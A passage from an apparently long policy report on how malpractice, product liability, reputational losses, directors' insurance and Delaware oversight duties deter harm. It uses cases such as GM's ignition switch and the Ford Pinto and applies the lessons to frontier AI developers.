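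An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review may have missed real effects. The review combined studies of legal reforms, some of them subtle, with studies that measured liability by the number of claims or the cost of premiums. The number of claims is especially hard to interpret because bad care causes claims. If hospitals with worse care are sued more, comparing hospitals can make liability look useless or harmful even where it prevents some injuries.

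The editorial also notes that doctors know little about malpractice law and don't respond much to actual differences in their exposure. Surveys that Silver and colleagues cite suggest that doctors overestimate the risk. This poor knowledge of the law and the risk could explain why so many studies of legal reforms find no effect. A doctor who barely knows that her state has capped damages, and whose premium depends mostly on her specialty, has little reason to become less careful. A military doctor can see much more easily that the soldier he is treating has no right to sue.

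Hospitals are different, because they may pay claims from their own funds and employ people to track them. A cap on damages might lead a hospital to spend less on preventing infections even if its surgeons had never heard of the cap. That would fit Zabinski and Black's result, since their indicators count harm that depends on hospital procedures as well as doctors' decisions. But their study did not measure hospitals' spending on safety, so this explanation is a guess.

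The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Frakes and Gruber found a clear change in testing but no measurable change in health. If they had looked only at deaths, they would have concluded that liability did nothing, and from tests alone they might have mistaken the extra tests for better care. The evidence that liability changes what doctors do is much stronger than the evidence that it makes patients safer.

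### What hospitals learn from lawsuits

Many doctors and policymakers believe that lawsuits make care less safe. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (Hyman and Silver 2005) describes the conventional view that fear of liability leads medical staff to hide their mistakes. A hospital cannot fix a problem that nobody reports. Ramakrishnan's concern that AI developers will avoid investigating risks follows the same logic.

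Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, surveyed and interviewed hospital staff about how hospitals use information from lawsuits. Hospitals already had systems for collecting reports of errors and studying their causes, and they added information from claims. In a newspaper article about the research, Schwartz explains that lawsuits can reveal errors that staff never reported. Discovery can produce details that an internal review missed. A run of claims may point to a dangerous procedure or department, and hospitals also use closed cases for teaching.

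Hospital staff fail to report many errors, but Schwartz argues that studies show the threat of litigation is not the cause. Hospitals have also become more open without any cap on damages. She suggests that limiting lawsuits could make hospitals less safe by depriving them of information.

Claims are a poor sample of medical errors, because few injured patients sue and a large settlement does not always mean bad care. Hospital staff told Schwartz that they take this into account. Her evidence comes largely from the people who run these systems, who have reason to think well of them, and it does not measure how many injuries the systems prevented. But it does show that an organisation can learn from lawsuits even when its employees do not pay the damages. Most police departments in her earlier research did not learn from such lawsuits.

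### Disclosing errors and offering compensation

In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System went further and began to look for its own errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault, without waiting for a lawsuit. If hospitals were right to keep errors secret for fear of liability, this policy should have been expensive.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the system's claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims and lawsuits became less frequent, cases ended sooner and total liability costs fell. Spending on legal defence dropped by 61%, according to Disabled World. One possible explanation is that some patients sue mainly to find out what happened, and have less reason to sue once the hospital has told them.

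The study covers a single health system and has no comparison group. Paid malpractice claims were falling across the country in the same years, so Michigan's costs might have dropped without the programme. Kachalia said several factors could be responsible. Co-author Richard Boothman was the health system's chief risk officer and had an interest in the programme's success.

Michigan's results are good evidence that a hospital can admit its errors without going broke, but weaker evidence that admitting them makes patients safer. A hospital can reduce its claims by treating injured patients decently afterwards, even if the number of injuries stays the same. Prompt payment also spares the doctor a deposition and perhaps years of worry, so any improvement in care depends on the hospital acting on the errors it finds.

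## Defective cars: what lawsuits make public

When a faulty car part kills someone, the family usually sues the manufacturer, not the engineer who approved the part. Product liability cases do not ordinarily depend on which employee was responsible, as Bell (2016) notes in *Recalling the Lawyers*. The company pays the damages, much as a hospital or city does.

US carmakers also answer to a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also repair the cars for free, replace them or refund their owners. A manufacturer that announces a defect before knowing how to repair it may have to replace the cars or buy them back, at enormous cost. Engineers may therefore want to keep testing, while lawyers may want an early recall to limit the company's liability.

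### The General Motors ignition switch

In the late 1990s, General Motors (GM) began developing a new ignition switch for its small cars. The key turned so easily that an accidental knock could move it from "run" to "accessory", which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. The switch failed GM's specification, but the engineer in charge, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved it. GM installed it in the Saturn Ion from the 2003 model year and in the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2005.

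Drivers soon reported that their cars were stalling on the road. Because a GM committee classed the problem as "moderate" rather than as a safety issue, GM considered cost in deciding whether to fix it. In February 2005, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM warned dealers but not customers, and asked dealers to suggest that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

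In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that keeping the number broke GM's rules and that the new design cost nothing extra. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) gives a higher but still low cost of 90 cents a car plus about $400,000 for tooling.

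Because the part number hadn't changed, GM's own investigators believed for years that every Cobalt had the same switch. Airbags were failing to inflate in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, so the investigators ruled out the switch as the cause.

By 2011, GM staff knew about the pattern and suspected the switch. The outside lawyers who defended GM in court warned that the company might owe punitive damages for leaving the problem unsolved for so long, but their warning did not speed up the investigation.

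Bell's account of GM's legal department suggests one reason why. In-house lawyers could approve settlements of up to $2m among themselves, and a committee could approve up to $5m. Only larger settlements needed the general counsel's approval, so GM could settle claims over one fatal crash after another without its top lawyer approving any of the payments. No in-house lawyer sat on the three-person committee that decided on recalls. As in many police departments, the people who handled the claims did not control the conduct that caused them.

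### The Melton family's lawsuit

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 when her Cobalt crashed. Her family sued GM and hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who took apart switches from different years and found that the design had changed. Questioned by the family's lawyer in a 2013 deposition, DeGiorgio acknowledged an electrical change to the switch but said he knew of no mechanical change, although he had approved one. He had also told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

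Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, wrote in his *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) to a Senate committee that GM's investigators did not understand that the switch had changed until Hood compared the parts. They could have made the same comparison years earlier, but they trusted their colleague's answer, which the family Hood was working for had good reason to doubt.

GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 but did not announce a recall until February 2014, ten months after Hood's discovery. GM staff kept the investigation outside the normal recall process until they could fully explain and handle the problem, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The recall initially covered about 780,000 cars and grew to 2.59 million (Bloomberg, 2015).

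### Who paid, and who lost a job

GM expected to pay victims more than $600m through a compensation fund, according to a company statement that Car News Cafe reproduced. It also paid the federal government $900m to defer criminal charges and $575m to settle most of the civil suits, according to the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*. The total is about $2.1bn, of which roughly $1.2bn was compensation and civil settlements.

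The fund attributed 124 deaths and 274 injuries to the switch. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths when it reached its agreement with prosecutors in September 2015.

Many of the shareholders who bore these costs did not own GM when it made the decisions. The old company's bankruptcy in 2009 wiped out its shareholders, and a new company took over the business. The bankruptcy also released the new GM from many claims against the old one. Steinzor (2015) notes that the company successfully invoked this protection against many consumer suits while its chief executive, Mary Barra, was apologising to Congress. An appeals court limited the protection in 2016.

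Some GM employees lost their jobs, though not their savings, and prosecutors charged no individuals. The company dismissed 15 people after Valukas's investigation, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). It disciplined five others. At least five in-house lawyers had to leave. DeGiorgio lost his job, and newspapers around the world named him as the engineer responsible.

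Senior executives lost less. Valukas cleared both Barra, who had become chief executive only weeks before the recall, and the general counsel, Michael Millikin. Barra kept her job, and Millikin announced his retirement that October. Valukas complained that so many committees had considered the switch that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable". A company cannot easily penalize the person who made a decision if nobody can tell who that was.

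GM had commissioned the report, and some critics thought it too lenient. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that Valukas had not examined the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch, or the 2,004 death and injury claims GM had reported to NHTSA for the recalled cars. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but GM later admitted to prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers.

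### What changed at GM

GM reorganised its safety investigations and hired more investigators, a spokesman told Insurance Journal (2014). It also recalled far more cars. Fortune (2015) counted 84 recalls covering 27 million US vehicles. Some of these recalls probably cleared a backlog of old problems, so they show that GM became quicker to admit faults, but not that it designed safer cars.

The Melton suit was largely responsible for the discovery that led to the first recall. The damages played a smaller part, since GM had been settling claims for years without fixing the switch, and it made the large payments only after the recall. By then, GM also faced congressional hearings and a criminal investigation, and its agreement with prosecutors put its recall process under an independent monitor. Any of these could have made it more cautious.

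Customers seem to have put little pressure on GM. Fortune's *The imperfect math of the automobile recall* (2014) found that the recalls did not appear to be hurting sales. People shopped for Chevrolets and Buicks, and the GM name appeared more prominently in the news than in showrooms.

### The Ford Pinto and its famous memo

The best-known story about product liability is about the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the popular version, which the plaintiffs' law firm Milberg repeats on its website, Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost less than fixing the car.

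The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford did write a memo comparing the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save. But it wrote the memo for NHTSA, which was considering a new safety rule, and the analysis concerned leaks when cars rolled over, not rear-end collisions. Improving 12.5 million cars and light trucks of all makes, at $11 each, would have cost about $137m, against estimated benefits of $49.5m. The memo valued each life at $200,000, which was NHTSA's estimate of the loss to society, not an estimate of what Ford would pay in court.

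In the most famous Pinto lawsuit, the judge did not let the plaintiffs use the memo to argue for punitive damages. The jury heard other evidence, including that fuel tanks had failed in crash tests and that Ford had not made cheap design changes. In 1978 it awarded $125m in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned at 13. The judge reduced this to $3.5m. Gary Schwartz accepted that Ford had weighed cost against safety, as all carmakers do, and that the Pinto had a worse record than most cars for fires after rear-end collisions.

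Ford paid the damages. It recalled 1.5 million cars a few months after the verdict, but a magazine exposé and an NHTSA investigation had already put it under pressure, so the recall can't be attributed to the verdict alone. Indiana prosecutors brought criminal charges over another fatal fire, but only against the company, and a jury acquitted it in 1980.

The Pinto case shows how reputational deterrence can go wrong. Lawsuits and journalists made facts about the car public, but most people remember a calculation that Ford never made. A company might conclude that it matters less to fix dangerous designs than to avoid putting a price on safety in writing.

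### Do lawsuits cause recalls?

Other recalls besides the ignition switch recall have followed private lawsuits. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examines several, including those of Takata airbags, which could explode, and of faulty headlamps on the Dodge Charger. Plaintiffs' lawyers can take cars apart, question engineers and demand documents, and they earn more if they find something. Reynolds argues that they have uncovered defects that regulators, and sometimes manufacturers, did not know about.

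Recalls that followed litigation were on average four times as large as other recalls, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the right to sue. The vast majority also involved more dangerous defects.

These figures do not show that lawsuits caused the recalls. Lawyers prefer cases with serious injuries and many potential clients, so they would sue over the largest and most dangerous defects even if their suits had no effect on recalls. A recall can also come before the lawsuit. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers* (2025), a defence law firm's briefing, says plaintiffs increasingly use recalls as a starting point for class actions. The histories of individual recalls are better evidence because they can show whether the manufacturer knew about the defect before the plaintiff's expert found it. In the ignition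 switch case, GM suspected the switch but did not know it had changed.

### Why proof of fault produces information

What a lawsuit uncovers may depend on what the plaintiff has to prove. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence suits reveal more than strict liability suits. Only a negligence plaintiff has to show that the defendant could reasonably have avoided the harm, so her lawyers ask what the defendant knew and when, and how its conduct compared with that of its competitors.

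These answers help other people decide whether to keep dealing with the defendant. A patient learns little from hearing that an operation went wrong, since some operations always do, but she will go elsewhere if a trial reveals that the surgeon's hands shake. Jacob and Shapira use this difference to explain why doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Insurers would have paid the damages either way, but doctors would have avoided public findings that they had practised badly.

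Jacob and Shapira list four conditions for bad news to damage a reputation: someone has to reveal the facts, enough people have to hear them, the source has to be credible, and the audience has to blame a flaw that is likely to cause harm again. As an example of the last condition, investors punished airlines for crashes caused by poor maintenance but not for those caused by unexpected weather. Litigation can help meet all four conditions. Discovery produces documents, witnesses testify under oath, judges' opinions explain how the harm happened, and journalists who report accurately from court records have protection against libel suits.

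The ignition switch case supports only part of this theory. Hood's discovery came from examining the switch, and the Meltons would have needed that evidence under strict product liability too, because they had to prove the car was defective. The need to prove fault mattered more for finding out who had known. It gave the family's lawyer a reason to ask DeGiorgio about his decisions, and his false answer ruined his reputation. The compensation fund worked more like strict liability. It determined whether the switch had caused each crash, so it produced a much better count of the dead but no explanation of GM's decisions.

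Much of that explanation came from Valukas and the prosecutors, who began work after the recall. The civil suit prompted their investigations but did not uncover the whole history. GM's sales held up after the history became public, so the information affected Congress, prosecutors and GM's directors more than car buyers.

### What stays secret

A settlement can require the plaintiff to stay silent, and a judge's protective order can stop the parties from sharing documents obtained in discovery. So the first family to sue may learn about a defect while other drivers remain at risk. Plaintiffs often accept secrecy because they lose nothing by it and the company will pay extra for it.

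Defence lawyers say that protective orders do not prevent regulators from acting, because regulators can subpoena the documents those orders cover. A former NHTSA official called this argument a "catch-22" in the Lincoln Daily News' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators*. An agency has to know that evidence exists before it can demand it.

Lawyers' own records have further protection. Valukas's team interviewed hundreds of witnesses, and plaintiffs suing GM asked for the interview notes. The court ruled that the notes remained privileged, according to Alston & Bird (2015). The public could read the conclusions of the investigation, which GM had paid for, but plaintiffs could not check them against the notes.

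Companies can also make their documents less revealing from the start. In a 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA published in 2014, GM told staff to avoid the word "defect" and write "does not perform to design" instead. Such wording makes a document less useful to a plaintiff, but it can also make it less useful to a colleague trying to find out why people are dying. If fault has to be proved from internal records, fault-based liability produces the most information in court but also gives companies the strongest reason to keep poor records.

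### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell, who had earlier studied penalties on individual employees, questioned the value of product liability in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set standards and order recalls. If these pressures already lead a carmaker to take nine out of ten worthwhile precautions, liability can add only the tenth, while legal costs arise in every case. They estimated that for each dollar victims receive, lawyers and administration cost about another dollar. They also pointed out that many victims already have insurance.

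They found no good statistical evidence that liability had reduced car accidents. They did not claim this was true of every product, and they thought liability was more useful where customers know little about the danger and regulation is weak.

The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that Polinsky and Shavell had demanded too much evidence that liability works and too little that markets and regulation do. Markets and regulators also rely partly on information from lawsuits, so their success depends partly on liability. Goldberg and Zipursky added that the law gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer to account, which has value even if it deters nobody.

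The exchange took place before GM's ignition switch recall, which offers some support to each side. GM did not fix a cheap part despite years of claims, and it made its most visible reforms after a public scandal and a criminal investigation. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability. The Cato Institute goes further and complains that fear of bad publicity makes carmakers agree to recalls too readily.

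But the alternatives also failed. GM's sales held up, and NHTSA had data that pointed to the problem but did not analyse it properly. A plaintiff's expert found what both the company and its regulator had missed. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) suggests that courts may sometimes produce better safety information than agencies because each side has a strong reason to challenge the other's evidence and courts are less exposed to lobbying. On this evidence, Goldberg and Zipursky are right that lawsuits help regulators do their job, although one spectacular case cannot show that the benefits of product liability exceed its costs.

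Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier AI than for cars. Cars are familiar products, and their makers have to report defects to a specialised agency that can order recalls. Customers often cannot judge the dangers of AI, and its developers face much less regulation. Liability may also discourage developers from investigating those dangers, so Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check their work before anyone is hurt.

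## Corporate fraud and pollution: reputation and directors' insurance

Studies of corporate fraud suggest that a bad reputation can cost a company a lot of money. When a company's accounts turn out to be false, its market value often falls by far more than it will ever pay in fines and damages. But General Motors kept its customers after the ignition switch scandal, which suggests that the loss may be small.

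### Measuring a lost reputation

Nobody can observe a reputation directly, so economists estimate its loss from share prices. They take the fall in a company's market value when its misconduct becomes public, after allowing for movements in the stock market as a whole. From this they subtract the fines and damages that the company will have to pay. If the misconduct was false accounting, they also subtract the value that the company never really had. They attribute the remainder to reputation:

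reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − damages − correction of false accounts.

Suppose a company worth $1bn reveals that it overstated its assets by $50m. Its shares fall by 32% on a day when the market falls by 2%, so the news accounts for about 30 percentage points of the fall, or $300m. The company later pays a $10m fine and $20m to settle a shareholders' lawsuit. Investors value companies in its industry at 1.4 times their recorded assets, so the false assets had added about $70m to its market value. Subtracting this $70m and the $30m in legal penalties from the $300m leaves a reputational loss of $200m, nearly seven times the penalties.

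The remainder covers more than most people mean by reputation. It includes lost sales and the higher interest charged by nervous lenders, but also the cost of new financial controls and the time managers spend on the investigation. It also includes any error in the other terms. If the news also convinced investors that the business would grow more slowly than expected, the correction might be $170m instead of $70m, and the reputational loss would be half as large.

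Shareholders bear this loss, just as they bear damages. The executive in the earlier example, who owned 0.5% of her company, would lose $1m of the $200m.

### What fraud costs a company

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) applied this approach to companies accused of fraud. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff is a finance professor, the companies lost an average of $60.8m in share value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that.

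Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) used a more precise version of this method in a larger study, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, which covered all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, brought most of the cases. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value on news of the misconduct, or $152.5bn in total. Fines and class-action settlements made up about 9% of the loss, and the correction of false accounts about 25%. The remaining two-thirds was damage to reputation, which was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

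For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Of the $3.08, $2.71 came from lost reputation and 36 cents from legal penalties.

Karpoff and colleagues made several choices that probably understate the reputational loss. They treated each company's largest write-off in the period as a correction of false accounts, although many write-offs had ordinary business causes. They also left out losses on days without a specific announcement, and about a third of the companies went bankrupt during the study. But the estimate assumes that investors correctly predicted the fines and settlements, some of which came years later.

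### What the responsible managers lost

Losing her job will matter to an executive even if a fall in the value of her shares barely does. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for false accounts in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had explicitly fired most of them. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more or if the company was better governed. Many also lost money on their own shares, paid fines to the SEC or faced restrictions on future work. Just over a quarter faced criminal penalties, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

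The police officers, doctors and car engineers in the earlier cases usually lost far less. But enforcement often lasted more than four years, and some of the 93% would have left in that time anyway. The figure also leaves out responsible managers whom the authorities never named. It may be out of date too, since misreporting had milder consequences after 2003, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade magazine.

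Civil damages explain these dismissals only to a limited extent. Every case in the sample involved the SEC or prosecutors, who can fine individuals, ban them from running public companies or seek prison sentences. Shareholders brought a class action or derivative suit in only 39% of the cases in the companion study of companies. A board that fires its finance chief during an SEC investigation may be trying to satisfy the regulator, reassure investors or replace someone it no longer trusts, and it would have all three reasons even if nobody sued for damages.

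### Penalties without lawsuits in Britain

In US fraud cases, bad news comes out in stages as a company admits a problem, regulators investigate and shareholders sue, so it is hard to tell how much each event lowered the share price. British regulators used to keep investigations secret until they finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. British shareholders also almost never sued.

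Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this system to study announcements from 2001 to 2011. From 83 cases involving listed companies or their subsidiaries, they excluded those in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the share price. In the remaining 40 cases, shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.27% of the companies' value, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%, roughly nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together.

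Share-price reactions differed sharply depending on whom the company had wronged. In the 26 cases where it had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products, its shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14, it had wronged people who did not do business with it, for example by neglecting controls against money laundering or by manipulating the market. Those companies' shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24% on average, even though their fines were larger relative to their size.

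Fourteen cases are too few to rule out an average fall of around 2%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it persisted when Armour and colleagues put back many of the cases they had excluded. They also checked whether the reputational losses arose because investors expected the company to lose the profits from the forbidden activity, but companies that had clearly profited from their misconduct did not suffer larger losses than the others.

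### Polluters and their neighbours

Pollution is a larger test because it mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) covers 283 cases from 1980 to 1991. In one, a storage tank owned by the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and nearby residents sued.

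Shares fell by an average of 1.58% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.92% when the first report was of a charge or lawsuit. The average fine or damages award was $9.4m, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $60m. These legal costs were about as large as the fall in market value, so almost none of the fall could be attributed to damaged reputation.

The published version, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), reached the same conclusion with more cases. It covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Companies with larger legal penalties had larger market losses, as one would expect if investors were mainly predicting the legal costs. Other researchers have since reproduced the result and found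 no significant reputational loss in newer cases either. They also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

Lott and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they cannot punish the company by refusing to buy its products, because they never bought any. The company's customers could stop buying, but they have little selfish reason to, because the plating is as good as before. But a company that cheats its customers gives each of them a selfish reason to leave or demand better terms. Lenders and investors react the same way to false accounts, because they relied on those accounts to decide what to pay.

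Polluting could plausibly turn customers and officials against a company, but such reactions were too rare or too weak to appear in the averages. Some customers care about strangers and will join a boycott. Local officials may refuse a polluter permission for its next plant, and buyers may suspect that a company that hides its waste also hides defects in its products. In a few famous cases, these reactions may have been expensive for the company.

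### Does reputation deter more than damages?

The fraud studies support the claim that companies caught cheating customers or investors lose more through reputation than through legal penalties. That is narrower than the claim, often made by people who want fewer lawsuits, that reputation deters companies more than damages do. Reputational losses were larger partly because the legal penalties were so small. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies in the US accounting study, and more than half the companies paid no legal penalty at all. If the penalties had been five times as large, the ratio of reputational to legal losses would have dropped from about 7.5 to 1.5, even with the same reputational losses.

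Reputational losses also depend on the type of case. Armour and colleagues cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), who found smaller losses in a large sample of ordinary corporate lawsuits. Accounting scandals that draw the SEC's attention are among the worst ways a listed company can harm its investors, so they are a poor guide to what the average lawsuit costs.

The size of a loss also doesn't show how well it deters misconduct. The studies look at companies that the authorities accused or punished, so they mostly describe cases in which the fear of losing a reputation had already failed to prevent misconduct. They did not count the companies that stayed honest because they feared exposure. In a 2013 survey by Ilia Dichev and colleagues, 60% of chief financial officers thought that companies misreport because they expect to get away with it. Someone who expects that will not worry much about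 reputation or damages.

Reputation is a poor substitute for liability when the victims are strangers to the company. Polluters lost roughly what the law made them pay, so abolishing liability would remove most of the financial cost of polluting.

An AI developer can harm both its customers and people who have no dealings with it. If a customer follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, other customers may leave when they hear about it. If a criminal uses a model to write malware that disables a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. Some business customers might still leave if the incident made them doubt that the model was safe for their own use. But if the model works well for those who pay for it, the evidence from pollution suggests that legal penalties would have to provide most of the deterrence.

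### What litigation does to a reputation

In *Law and Reputation* (2020), the legal scholar Roy Shapira argues that litigation also helps determine how much a scandal damages the reputations of a company and its leaders. When the scandal breaks, outsiders know that something went wrong but not why. The executives may have lied, been careless or had bad luck, and they usually blame bad luck. Evidence from later litigation helps outsiders judge which explanation to believe. It can repair a reputation as well as ruin one, since it sometimes shows that the company behaved sensibly.

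A defendant can therefore win in court and still end up with a worse reputation. Disney's shareholders sued its directors over a severance package of roughly $130m for Michael Ovitz, who had been the company's president for 14 months. The directors won in 2005, but the public learned more from the judge's long opinion than it could have from any damages award. The opinion described in unflattering detail how Michael Eisner, the chief executive, had hired his friend Ovitz and kept the board at a distance.

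Share prices give Shapira's theory some support. In the US accounting cases, shares fell by about 25% on average when the first signs of trouble emerged, by nearly 9% when shareholders filed a class action and by 4% when the parties settled it. The later falls suggest that investors learned something new from the lawsuits, though they may have learned only that the legal bill would be higher. The largest fall usually came before any lawsuit, and in more than half of the first announcements the company itself admitted accounting irregularities.

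Settlements weaken the effect Shapira describes, because they typically end a case before trial and without an admission of wrongdoing. Critics similarly complain that deferred prosecution agreements, like the one General Motors signed, lack the stigma of a conviction. Alexander and Arlen point out that these critics assume, without testing it, that a conviction would damage a company's reputation more.

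### Why directors and officers seldom pay

Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what directors and officers owe their company. Shareholders who think the directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, personally liable for approving a sale of the company too hastily. The state legislature responded the next year by allowing companies to adopt exculpation clauses, which free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. The clauses cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith or knowingly broke the law. Since 2022, companies have also been able to extend exculpation to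 senior officers, but not in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

Exculpation does not limit claims by people outside the company, so someone injured by its product can still sue an executive who personally took part in the wrong. But Delaware law allows the company to pay the executive's damages and legal costs if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. In a derivative suit, the company can pay her legal costs but not the damages, since it would be compensating itself with its own money.

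Directors' and officers' insurance fills that gap, because Delaware lets companies buy coverage even for payments they could not make themselves. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion commonly applies only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, which a settlement avoids.

This gives both sides a strong reason to settle within the policy limit. Suppose shareholders bring a derivative suit for $400m against directors who have $100m of insurance and $30m of their own. If the shareholders prove deliberate fraud at trial, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the company would then collect at most $30m. It would do better to settle for the full $100m, even if it were certain to win. Defence costs usually come out of the same limit, so longer litigation also leaves less to collect. Texas doctors kept their savings for much the same reason.

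For *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for cases in which outside directors of public companies, who are not also executives, had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. They found 13 in 25 years. The best known followed the accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, where outside directors agreed in 2005 to pay about $13m and $25m respectively. Both companies had gone bankrupt, and the pension fund leading the WorldCom suit insisted that the directors pay a substantial part of their personal wealth.

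The WorldCom settlement shows that plaintiffs who care enough can make directors pay personally. Most find it easier to take the insurer's money, as the patients' lawyers in Texas did. The count also leaves out executives, who are more likely to have committed the wrong.

Directors may still lose standing, and a scandal that ended a director's career on other boards could cost more than many settlements. The evidence for such losses is mixed. Karpoff and colleagues cite two studies that found little sign of reputational harm to directors of companies sued for fraud, and another that found outside directors lost board seats at other companies.

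### Insurers that do not monitor

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the directors' insurance industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers almost never tried to prevent the mistakes they would have to pay for, although insurers of small-town police departments do. Underwriters examined a company's accounts and management before they set a price, and charged more if they disliked what they saw. But once they had sold the policy, they seldom checked on the company's conduct or required it to change anything.

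One explanation is that managers choose the insurance and do not want an insurer telling them how to run the company. An insurer that tried to would lose business to less demanding rivals. Unlike a small town, a large company can usually find cover elsewhere or do without some of it. Higher premiums could still discourage bad management, but they are a minor expense for a large company, and its shareholders pay them.

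Baker and Griffith suggested making companies publish what they pay for directors' insurance and how much cover they have, so that investors could see which companies the underwriters considered risky. This would turn a weak financial incentive into a reputational one, but only if investors paid attention to premiums.

### Punitive damages in California

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages. The state's Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). An insurer had turned down a chance to settle a claim within the policy limit, and a jury then ordered the insured company to pay $1m in punitive damages on top of compensation. The company argued that the insurer should cover the $1m because settling would have prevented the award. The court refused, because punitive damages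 would not punish a wrongdoer who could pass them on to an insurer.

A company can still avoid the ban by settling, as cities with similar rules have done. If a court enters judgment against the company, its shareholders pay, so the ban moves the cost from the insurer to the company, but not necessarily to the person who decided.

Another California rule may matter more to executives. To win punitive damages from a company for an employee's act, a plaintiff must generally show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly kept a dangerous employee on. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore have a financial reason to find out what senior people knew and to question them under oath.

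### The duty to watch for trouble

Exculpation does not cover bad faith, and Delaware courts have decided that directors can act in bad faith by making no effort to oversee the company. The idea comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250m after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The case established a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to the board, and to respond when it reveals one. A director breaches the duty by making no such effort or by consciously ignoring the warnings, but not merely by doing the job badly.

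For two decades, judges dismissed almost all of these claims. But in 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, although safe food was central to the business.

Oversight liability partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating risks, because a board can breach its duty by avoiding learning about a danger. But the duty has mostly concerned compliance with laws, such as food safety rules, and there are still few laws on how to build a frontier model. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The judge thought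 the board had supervised cybersecurity poorly, but the company had not broken any law that would make the failure look like bad faith.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

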